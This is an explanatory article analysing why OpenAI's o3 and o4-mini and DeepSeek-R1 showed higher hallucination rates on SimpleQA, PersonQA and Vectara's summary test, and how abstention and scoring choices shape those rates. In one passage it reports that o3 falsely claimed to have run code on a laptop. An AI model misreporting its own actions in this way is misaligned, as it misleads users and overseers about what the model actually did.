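# Rising hallucination rates in the 2025 reasoning models: o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1

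## Background: the models, the tests and what was expected of reasoning

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, and they can produce a wrong date of birth as fluently as a right one. From late 2024 several companies released reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by trial and reward, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 the American company OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave more wrong answers than its earlier model o1 on two tests of factual knowledge. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how closely their summaries keep to a source text, reported a higher hallucination rate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3.

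The word hallucination covers several faults, and a test for one does not measure the others. A model may give a wrong answer from memory, such as the wrong year for a treaty. It may add claims that are not in a text the user supplied, such as an article it was asked to summarize. It may also make false claims about its own actions, such as saying it ran a program when it had no way to run one. OpenAI's two tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA, count only wrong answers from memory.

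### The models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, together with a smaller model, o1-mini. According to TechTarget, the full o1 became generally available on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, describing o3 as its most powerful reasoning model and o4-mini as a smaller one for fast, cheap use (*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, 2025). The company said it had increased the computing power for this kind of training by another order of magnitude in developing o3. It also reported that outside experts had found 20 percent fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks.

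DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that answers without a long chain of thought, on 26 December 2024 (*Introducing DeepSeek-V3*, 2024). It released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 (*DeepSeek-R1 Release*, 2025).

These pairs of models support different conclusions. Because o1 was already a reasoning model, a rise from o1 to o3 cannot show what happens when a developer adds reasoning to a model that had none. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to that experiment, since both were built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The comparison is still imperfect because the two models' later training overlapped. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 partly on the reasoning of a model from the R1 series, a method called distillation. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some of V3's training examples.

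### How a reasoning model learns

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a usable product through further training. For reasoning models, much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With an outcome-based reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the steps that led to it.

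In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, OpenAI says that it trains the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it gives no formula for the reward. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe their method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A fixed rule checked each result, for example by comparing the model's boxed number with the known answer or by running its code on test cases. The model received a reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

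The training algorithm compares each solution with the others in its group. If solution *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its score (the "advantage") is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else 0, every solution has the right format, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct solution then scores about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. A solution that ended in "I don't know" would score −0.58, the same as a wrong answer.

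This procedure produced an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The released R1 went through more stages. Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and applied reinforcement learning again. They then added supervised training, in which the model imitates sample answers, and included writing tasks. A last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. It included general instructions only in the final 400 steps, when reward models scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness. So R1's training was mostly, though not purely, outcome-based, and the fixed rules applied to mathematics, code and logic, not to questions about people or dates. Experiments are needed to show whether habits learned on such problems carry over to questions of fact.

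### SimpleQA and its limits

OpenAI published SimpleQA in October 2024. It consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test was built. The researchers hired people, called AI trainers, to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. Each trainer had to link to a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

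They also selected for difficulty. While writing a question, a trainer looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 so that the test would include some easier questions. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), describes the rule slightly differently, saying that most questions had to induce hallucinations from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

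To check quality, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to the third trainer, who had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as not specifying whether the distance between two cities meant driving or flying. From this, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the test, or roughly 130 questions, is faulty.

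A ChatGPT model grades each answer against the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect*: the answer contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the answer does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it. "I don't know" falls here.

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with the grader on two. Under the grading rules, an answer that names the wrong footballer gets the same grade whether it is hedged or fully confident. "Incorrect" on SimpleQA therefore covers somewhat more than false statements presented as fact.

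A SimpleQA score does not describe ordinary use, mainly because the questions were selected for difficulty. GPT-4o answered 61% of them wrongly, but the trainers had discarded questions that all four models got right, and most people ask chatbots easier questions than, for example, what day an album was certified gold. The models also worked without web search. The filter may distort comparisons too, because it used GPT-4 models and so probably lowered GPT-4o's score more than that of a model that makes different mistakes. This is less of a problem when comparing o1 with o3, since neither was used in the filter.

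Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions both alone and as part of a more complex request, and found that the two sets of answers disagreed systematically. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life. A model's low error rate on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence that its essays and reports are accurate.

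Researchers at Google later found wrong labels, an uneven spread of topics and redundant questions in SimpleQA, and they published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). These defects make the absolute scores less trustworthy. They have less effect on a comparison between two models that answered the same questions, because a faulty question usually counts against both. Sampling error is also small because the original set has so many questions. At a rate near 50%, it is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

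### Four ways to count

A test with three grades yields several rates, and news reports often quote only one. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 30.

- Its **accuracy** is 50%, the share of all questions answered correctly.
- Its **hallucination rate**, in the sense of OpenAI's tables, is 20%, the share of all questions answered wrongly.
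- Its **abstention** rate is 30%, the share of questions to which it gave no specific answer.
- Its **error rate among attempts** is 20 out of 70, or about 29%, because abstentions drop out of the calculation.

Suppose the developer changes the model so that it always answers, and it gets 8 of those 30 questions right and 22 wrong. Accuracy rises to 58%, but the hallucination rate more than doubles, to 42%, and users see more than twice as many false answers. This increase does not reflect a loss of knowledge, because the model's answers to the other 70 questions have not changed.

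Which version is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong answer, where the user of the test chooses *p*. With *p* = 0, the version that always answers scores 58 and the other scores 50. With *p* = 1, they score 16 and 30.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish false answers from abstentions. Guo and colleagues, for example, reported only the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for each stage of R1's training: 30.3% for R1-Zero, 17.8% after the first, conversational stage of R1 itself, and 30.1% for the finished model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the low point came from more false answers or more abstentions.

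OpenAI's system cards explain the hallucination rate only as a check of how often the model hallucinated, without giving a denominator. For SimpleQA, the figures show that the rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, rather than the share of attempted questions. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024) gave o1-mini a hallucination rate of 0.60. In the test by Wei and colleagues, o1-mini answered 63.4% of all questions wrongly, and 88.7% of those it attempted.

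### PersonQA

Much less is known about PersonQA. OpenAI (2024) used it in the updated *OpenAI o1 System Card* of 5 December 2024 and described it in one sentence, as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people that measures accuracy on attempted answers. OpenAI repeated that sentence in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. That month, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details.

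People outside OpenAI do not know how many questions PersonQA contains, who wrote them, whether the writers selected them for difficulty, or how the grader treats a hedged answer. Without the number of questions, they cannot calculate the sampling error. The denominator of the PersonQA rates is also uncertain. OpenAI reports these rates in the same table and under the same label as the SimpleQA rates, so it is reasonable to read both as shares of all questions, but no published count of answers confirms this.

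OpenAI's reported PersonQA scores for o1 have also changed. In December 2024 it reported an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives 0.47 and 0.16, and notes that the comparison values come from the latest versions of OpenAI's live models and may differ from the values at launch. Since accuracy changed by 8 points between versions of o1, small gaps on this test may mean little.

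### What OpenAI reported in 2024

When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, its first reasoning models looked better than their conventional counterparts. Wei and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, and the table shows their results in percent. The last column shows the share of attempted answers that were incorrect.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
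| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 88.7 |

The conventional models almost never declined to answer, while o1-preview did so on about one question in eleven and o1-mini on more than one in four. OpenAI said in its announcement that this may be because the reasoning models can use their reasoning to recognise when they do not know an answer, instead of hallucinating one.

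For the small models, abstention accounts for the whole improvement. o1-mini answered fewer questions than GPT-4o-mini, but its share of correct answers was no higher, and when it did answer, it was wrong almost as often. The larger models also gave more correct answers. Wrong answers fell by 12.7 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview, of which 8.2 points correspond to extra abstentions and 4.5 to extra correct answers.

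OpenAI offered its explanation as a possibility and reported no experiment that isolated it. Results from the same test give some reason to doubt it. Anthropic's Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which was a reasoning model, abstained far more often than o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35.0% of questions and the small Claude 3 Haiku on 75.3%. A model can evidently be trained to decline many questions without any training in long reasoning. The o1 models may therefore have abstained as much because of other training choices as because of reasoning, and a later reasoning model could abstain less often.

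Another result in the paper fits OpenAI's account better. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two figures roughly agreed for o1-preview, more closely than for the other models tested, so its consistency was a usable sign of whether it knew the answer. However, all the models overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

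OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations from its reasoning models than from GPT-4o in its system cards. In September 2024 it reported that o1-preview gave a wrong birthday in 32% of cases on an internal test, against 45% for GPT-4o. In short biographies and similar open-ended texts, o1-preview did only slightly better, averaging 0.78 incorrect statements against 0.82. In December OpenAI added PersonQA, where o1 had a hallucination rate of 0.20 and GPT-4o 0.30. If the rates are read as described above, o1 was wrong on about 27% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on about 38%, so o1's lower hallucination rate was not just a result of declining more questions.

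In the September card, however, OpenAI also reported anecdotal feedback that o1-preview and o1-mini tended to hallucinate more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Outside testers had also found o1-preview more convincing in some fields because its answers were more detailed, which could lead people to trust its errors. OpenAI repeated the favourable test results in the December card but left out the remark about feedback.

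The prevailing view was that reasoning would make models more accurate. OpenAI said its reasoning models learn to recognise their own mistakes. Techzine, covering o3, wrote that the company's reasoning models were supposed to be more accurate than conventional ones like GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o because they spend extra computing power working through a question before answering. On that view, a newer reasoning model with more training should have hallucinated less than o1. In April 2025, however, OpenAI reported that o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was about twice that of o1, and said it needed more research to understand why.

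## Wrong answers and withheld answers in the o3 and o4-mini results

The doubling on PersonQA appears in a table in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. The same table covers SimpleQA.

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

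On both tests, o3 gave more right answers than o1 and also more wrong ones, so o1 must have left more questions unanswered. The table has no column for unanswered questions, but they are central to comparing the two models.

OpenAI called o4-mini's PersonQA result expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The company considered this effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said that finding the cause would take more research. Its comment does not explain why a newer model would make more claims. One possible reason is that its training rewarded right answers and did not penalize wrong ones.

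When Willison copied out the system card's hallucination section on 21 April 2025, five days after the release, it covered only PersonQA. OpenAI must have added the SimpleQA figures by 5 May, when the New York Times printed them. The first news stories therefore relied on PersonQA, which nobody outside OpenAI could inspect.

### How the press and its critics read the table

Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credited the technology site TechCrunch with the first report. Most of the coverage described a reversal. TechSpot, for example, wrote that each generation of OpenAI's models had been slightly more accurate than the last until o3 and o4-mini. Futurism called o4-mini's 48 percent hallucination rate "abysmal". The bluntest headline was BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why*.

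Few of these stories dealt with accuracy. Techzine mentioned that o3 made more correct assertions as well as more incorrect ones, but neither it nor TechSpot printed the PersonQA accuracies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* quoted OpenAI's explanation at length but introduced it as a statement that both new models had underperformed on PersonQA. OpenAI had said that only of o4-mini, and o3 was the most accurate of the three models.

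A New York Times article, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, set off another round of coverage in May. The Star's version, *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), gives the hallucination rates for both tests but not the accuracies, so readers could not learn from it that o3 had also answered more questions correctly. Near the top, it mentions rates "as high as 79%" on one test. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* and The Week's *AI hallucinations are getting worse* all reported on the Times story.

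That 79 percent is o4-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, and the article compares it with 44 percent for o1, a larger model. A more natural comparison is o3-mini, the small reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports a rate of 80.3 percent for o3-mini on the same test, so the most alarming number in the coverage was not an increase over the previous small model.

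Several articles also put these scores next to different kinds of results. The Times added Vectara's figures for summaries. TechSpot and Futurism reported that o3 had falsely claimed to have run code on a laptop, which is an error about the model's own actions rather than a wrong answer from memory.

OpenAI did not dispute the figures. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told TechCrunch that research on reducing hallucinations was ongoing. Another spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the Times that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", but acknowledged the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. The April table offers no test of her general claim, because all three models in it are reasoning models. The company's 2024 results give it some support, since o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o on PersonQA.

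Willison found the rise from 0.16 to 0.33 interesting but doubted that one company's internal test, about which so little was known, deserved dozens of news stories. His objection became somewhat weaker when OpenAI added SimpleQA, a public test on which o3 also gave more wrong answers than o1, though by a much smaller margin.

*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post from mid-2025, agreed that hallucinations had increased but concluded that OpenAI had made its recent models overconfident and that reasoning was probably not to blame. The newer models declined fewer questions, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with the wrong answers increasing faster. The post also argued that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had moved in the same direction. The post's arithmetic is sound and can be extended.

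### Recovering the withheld answers

Suppose that every answer is right, wrong or withheld, and that OpenAI's two rates are both shares of all questions. Then the three shares add up to one, and subtraction gives the abstention rate:

abstention = 1 − accuracy − hallucination rate.

On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, and withheld an answer on the remaining 37%. It therefore attempted 63% of the questions and got about 25% of those wrong (0.16 / 0.63).

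| Model | PersonQA abstention | PersonQA error rate among attempts | SimpleQA abstention | SimpleQA error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.37 | 25% | 0.09 | 48% |
| o3 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.00 | 51% |
| o4-mini | 0.16 | 57% | 0.01 | 80% |

Since OpenAI rounded its figures to two decimals, each abstention rate could be off by about 0.01.

For SimpleQA, o1-mini's scores already supported the assumption, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post from later in 2025, confirms it for o4-mini. The post reports 24% right answers, 75% wrong answers and 1% abstentions, which add up to 100%, and the abstention rate matches the one derived from the April table.

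No such breakdown exists for PersonQA, but abstention would have fallen by a similar amount even if the assumption is wrong and the hallucination rate is a share of attempted questions only. In that case, the 0.47 of questions that o1 answered correctly would be 84% of its attempts, so it would have attempted 0.56 of the questions and withheld an answer on 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.12 withheld for o3, a fall of about 32 points, compared with 29 in the table. The error rate among attempts would have risen more steeply, from 16% to 33%, so the size of that rise does depend on how OpenAI counted.

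By this calculation, o1 declined more than a third of PersonQA's questions about people, and o3 declined about one in twelve. On SimpleQA, o1 declined only about one in eleven. A model that stops declining questions can add at most one wrong answer for each question it used to decline, so the effect is limited to 9 percentage points on SimpleQA and 37 on PersonQA. This probably explains why OpenAI found the effect minor on SimpleQA and pronounced on PersonQA.

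### What the extra answers were worth

Out of every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1. The net result was 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether that was a good exchange depends on *p*, the cost of a wrong answer in the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues proposed. The average scores are

- o1: 0.47 − 0.16*p*
- o3: 0.59 − 0.33*p*

The two scores are equal when 0.12 = 0.17*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 0.7. Below that value o3 scores higher, and above it o1 does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*p* = 1), o1 scores 0.31 and o3 0.26. On SimpleQA, o3 gave 2 more right answers per 100 questions than o1 and 7 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only when *p* is below about 0.3.

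o4-mini needs no such calculation against the two larger models. It had fewer right answers and more wrong ones than either of them on both tests, so it scores lower for any cost of zero or more.

Someone settling a pub argument may put *p* well below 0.7. With court documents and medical information, the Times article's examples, a wrong answer can easily do more harm than a right one does good. The error rate among attempts also matters in these cases, because users who cannot tell which answers are wrong have to check all of them. On PersonQA, about a quarter of o1's answers and more than a third of o3's were wrong.

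The rule also gives no points for an abstention, which is probably too low. A person who gets "I don't know" can look the answer up, and a chatbot with web access can do so itself. TechSpot noted that GPT-4o reached 90 percent accuracy on SimpleQA when it could search the web. If each abstention is worth 0.2 points because it prompts a search, o3 loses about 0.06 points per question relative to o1, because it abstained 29 fewer times per 100 questions. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer on PersonQA then falls from 0.7 to just under 0.4. If an abstention is worth more than about 0.41 points, o1 scores higher than o3 even with no penalty for wrong answers.

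These are averages over all the extra answers, some of which may have been well worth giving. A model that could separate its likelier guesses from its wild ones, and gave only the likelier ones, would do better than both o1 and o3.

### Less caution or less knowledge

The hallucination rate may have risen from o1 to o3 because o3 has the same factual knowledge but guesses more often. Or training may have made its factual knowledge worse, which would be more serious because instructing the model to be careful would not restore the lost facts.

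The rise in the error rate among attempted questions on PersonQA, from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3, does not by itself show lost knowledge, because the two models did not attempt the same questions. If o1 withheld an answer mainly when it was likely to be wrong, the questions it skipped were harder for it than the ones it answered, and a model that attempts them will have a higher error rate even if it has lost no knowledge. Suppose o3 repeated all of o1's answers, right and wrong, and then attempted 29 of the 37 questions that o1 had skipped, getting 12 right and 17 wrong. Its error rate would be 59% on the added questions and (16 + 17) / 92, or 36%, on all the questions it attempted, which matches the table.

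A very different history produces the same totals. The table below compares the two histories for 100 PersonQA questions. The numbers in the last column are invented for illustration.

| o1's result | Questions | o3 if it only became less cautious | o3 if it also lost some knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 47 right | 40 right, 7 wrong |
| Wrong | 16 | 16 wrong | 2 right, 14 wrong |
| Withheld | 37 | 12 right, 17 wrong, 8 withheld | 17 right, 12 wrong, 8 withheld |
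| o3's totals | 100 | 59 right, 33 wrong, 8 withheld | 59 right, 33 wrong, 8 withheld |

If o1 could have answered those 17 withheld questions correctly, as in the last column, it knew at least 64 answers. In that case, o3 gave 59 right answers because it stopped withholding, even though it had lost seven that o1 got right.

o3 was more accurate than o1, so it cannot have both known less and been just as cautious. Beyond that, the totals only set limits on how much each model knew. Had o1 been forced to answer every PersonQA question, it would have got between 47% and 84% right, depending on how many of the withheld answers it knew. For o3 the range is 59% to 67%. o1 withheld answers to 37 of every 100 questions, and it would have needed to get 12 of those right to reach o3's lower figure. That is possible, though it would mean that o1 often declined questions it could have answered. On SimpleQA,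 o1 withheld only 9 answers per 100 questions and would have matched o3 by getting 2 of them right. So the SimpleQA result gives almost no reason to think that o3 knows more than o1, and not much reason to think it knows less.

A researcher could decide between the two explanations by checking how o3 answered the questions that o1 got right. If o3 also got nearly all of them right, it lost little knowledge and the rise came from reduced caution. If it got many of them wrong, it lost some knowledge or became less able to retrieve it. The researcher would also have to run o1 twice, because a model's answers vary from run to run and only losses beyond that variation would count. OpenAI has published no such comparison. Anyone with access to both models could make one for SimpleQA, because its questions are public, but only OpenAI can make one for PersonQA.

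Until then, reduced caution is the better-supported explanation. It accounts for the totals on both tests without assuming any other change, and it fits the larger effect on the test where o1 had withheld more answers.

A model can abstain less without hallucinating more, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, had an accuracy of 62.5% and a hallucination rate of 37.1% on SimpleQA, according to OpenAI, so it declined fewer than one question in 200. It still gave fewer wrong answers than o1, which abstained more often, because it got so many more questions right. The pattern was the same on PersonQA, where GPT-4.5 had an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, so it abstained on about 3% of questions.

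OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* attributes lower hallucination rates to scaling up unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from large amounts of text without graded answers. For o3, OpenAI instead emphasised increased reinforcement learning, and o3's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 2 points higher than o1's. o3 therefore attempted nearly as many questions as GPT-4.5 but answered far fewer correctly.

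How often a model abstains also varies a good deal between companies. In August 2025 OpenAI published tests it had run on Anthropic's Claude models and its own, all without web browsing. The Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and hallucinated more. OpenAI credited the Claude models with awareness of their own uncertainty, but said that refusing so often limits their usefulness and that their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

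### Chance, and changes in the models being compared

Chance cannot explain the rise in wrong answers on SimpleQA. The hallucination rate rose by 7 points, more than three times the margin of error for the difference between two models. That margin is about 2.1 points, based on a margin of about 1.5 points for each model and treating their results as independent. The true margin is probably smaller, since both models answered the same questions.

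The 2-point gain in accuracy, however, is about the size of the margin of error, so the evidence that o3 gave more right answers than o1 on this kind of question is weak. The break-even penalty of 0.3 for a wrong answer is therefore a rough estimate. It could be close to 0, if o3 gained nothing in accuracy, or as high as about 0.8.

OpenAI has not released the number of questions in PersonQA, so the margins of error depend on an assumed test size. With 100 questions, the margin for the difference in hallucination rates would be about 12 points, and the observed rise of 17 points would exceed it. The 12-point gain in accuracy would fall within its margin of about 14 points. With 1,000 questions, both margins would shrink to around 4 points, and both differences would exceed them. The rise in wrong answers is therefore hard to attribute to chance unless PersonQA is very small.

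Changes in the models and in how OpenAI tests them may matter more than sampling. OpenAI compared o3 with a later version of o1 than the one in its December 2024 card. The earlier version had an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20, figures the DeepLearning.AI article repeated when GPT-4.5 came out. Against those figures, o3 gave 4 more right answers per 100 questions and 13 more wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is 1.65 times o1's rather than double, so the headline ratio depends partly on which version of o1 is used. But the tradeoff looks worse for o3, because the earlier o1 gave nearly as many right answers with far fewer wrong ones. The break-even penalty for a wrong answer drops from 0.7 to about 0.3.

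The change in o1 is a small example of the same trade-off in the opposite direction. Between the two sets of figures, its abstention rate rose from 0.25 to 0.37. It gave 8 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, and its error rate among attempted questions fell only slightly, from 27% to 25%.

GPT-4o's scores are even less consistent. OpenAI's December card gave its PersonQA hallucination rate as 0.30, and Techzine quoted the same figure from the GPT-4.5 card. The DeepLearning.AI article, covering the same launch, put it at 0.52. TechSpot wrote that o3 was more likely to make things up than GPT-4o. o3's rate of 0.33 is slightly worse than 0.30 but much better than 0.52.

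Even SimpleQA results vary between publications. o4-mini's accuracy was 20% in the April system card and 24% in OpenAI's later post. Because the questions were the same, the 4-point gap must come from the model version, the instructions, the grading or randomness in the answers. Differences of 2 or 3 points between models in such tables therefore deserve little weight, whatever the formal margin of error.

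### Whether small size explains o4-mini

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's high rate of wrong answers to its small size. If size were a sufficient explanation, earlier small models should have had similarly high rates, but TechSpot quoted a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8 percent for o3-mini, lower than that of the full o1. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the corresponding accuracy, along with figures for o1-mini. The table below adds SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues for o1-mini, the GPT-4.5 announcement for o3-mini, and the April system card for o4-mini. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

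| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1-mini | 19.6 | 27.4 | 53.0 | 58 |
| PersonQA, o3-mini | 21.7 | 14.8 | 63.5 | 41 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57 |
| SimpleQA, o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 89 |
| SimpleQA, o3-mini | 15.0 | 80.3 | 4.7 | 84 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 80 |

Model size does not explain the PersonQA result. o3-mini gave far fewer right answers than o4-mini but less than a third as many wrong ones, because it left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered. OpenAI does not disclose model sizes, so o4-mini may be bigger or smaller than o3-mini, but it evidently did not have less knowledge. It answered 47.5 more questions per 100, for a net increase of about 14 right answers and 33 wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, o4-mini scores higher than o3-mini only if the penalty for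 a wrong answer is less than about 0.43 of the credit for a right one.

Among the small reasoning models, the share of wrong answers on PersonQA fell by almost half from o1-mini to o3-mini, while accuracy rose slightly. The share of wrong answers then rose sharply with o4-mini.

The SimpleQA results give OpenAI's explanation more support. Both o3-mini and o4-mini answered almost every question and were wrong about four times in five, while o1 and o3 were wrong about half the time. The small models lacked the knowledge this test required, as one would expect. o4-mini's accuracy was 5 percentage points higher than o3-mini's, but its share of wrong answers was about the same.

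o3-mini withheld 63.5% of its answers on PersonQA but only 4.7% on SimpleQA. All the reasoning models in these tables withheld more on PersonQA, so the cause probably lies partly in the tests. The instructions or the grading may differ. Models may also refuse questions about people whether or not they know the answer, because developers train them to be careful with personal information. If so, part of the fall in abstention on PersonQA could reflect a change in how the newer models treat questions about people rather than a general readiness to guess. OpenAI has not published the answers that would settle this.

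A small model knows fewer facts, so it can answer fewer questions correctly. Whether it answers the rest wrongly or abstains depends on how its developer trained it. OpenAI applied its "more claims" explanation only to o3, but on PersonQA the explanation fits the change from o3-mini to o4-mini just as well.

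## Additions to a source text: DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

Much of the rise in OpenAI's tests came from o3 and o4-mini answering questions that earlier models had declined. This does not explain DeepSeek-R1's higher rate, which Vectara measured by giving models articles to summarize, a task they have little reason to decline. Summaries differ in how much they add that is not in the article.

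### Support and truth

Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it adds information the article does not support, even if that information is true. One of its articles consists of little more than the title *Weekly Idol* and the names of the show's two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. R1's summary correctly called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean television show, but Vectara counted the summary as a hallucination because the article does not mention South Korea. If the article had named the wrong host and R1 had repeated the error, Vectara would not have counted that as a hallucination.

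Vectara tests whether the source text supports a summary because its customers use language models to answer questions from their own documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A summary of a staff handbook that adds a statement about employment law, even a correct one, misleads readers about what the handbook contains.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vectara's public ranking works. The company took articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail, and left out explicit material that a model might refuse to summarize. The median article is about 217 words long, and a quarter have 42 words or fewer. Each model must write a concise summary using only information in the passage. A small classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then scores each summary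 from 0, for no support, to 1, for full support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM classifies as unsupported, so a summary with one added word can count as much as one with five invented facts.

Vectara, which built HHEM and sells hallucination detection, has a commercial interest in these results. It benefits when models appear unreliable and when HHEM catches errors that other judges miss. But it has released an open version of HHEM, and its *Hallucination Leaderboard* page links to the summaries, so outsiders can check its work.

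### A large gap under one judge and a small gap under others

In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported results judged by HHEM and by a panel of general-purpose language models. The panel checked each summary against its article using a method from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. Vectara wrote that this method averages three judges, but its table lists them in pairs. The figures below are hallucination rates in percent.

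| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 under all four judges, but the size of the gap varied widely. R1's rate was 3.7 times V3's under HHEM and about 1.5 times V3's under the panels.

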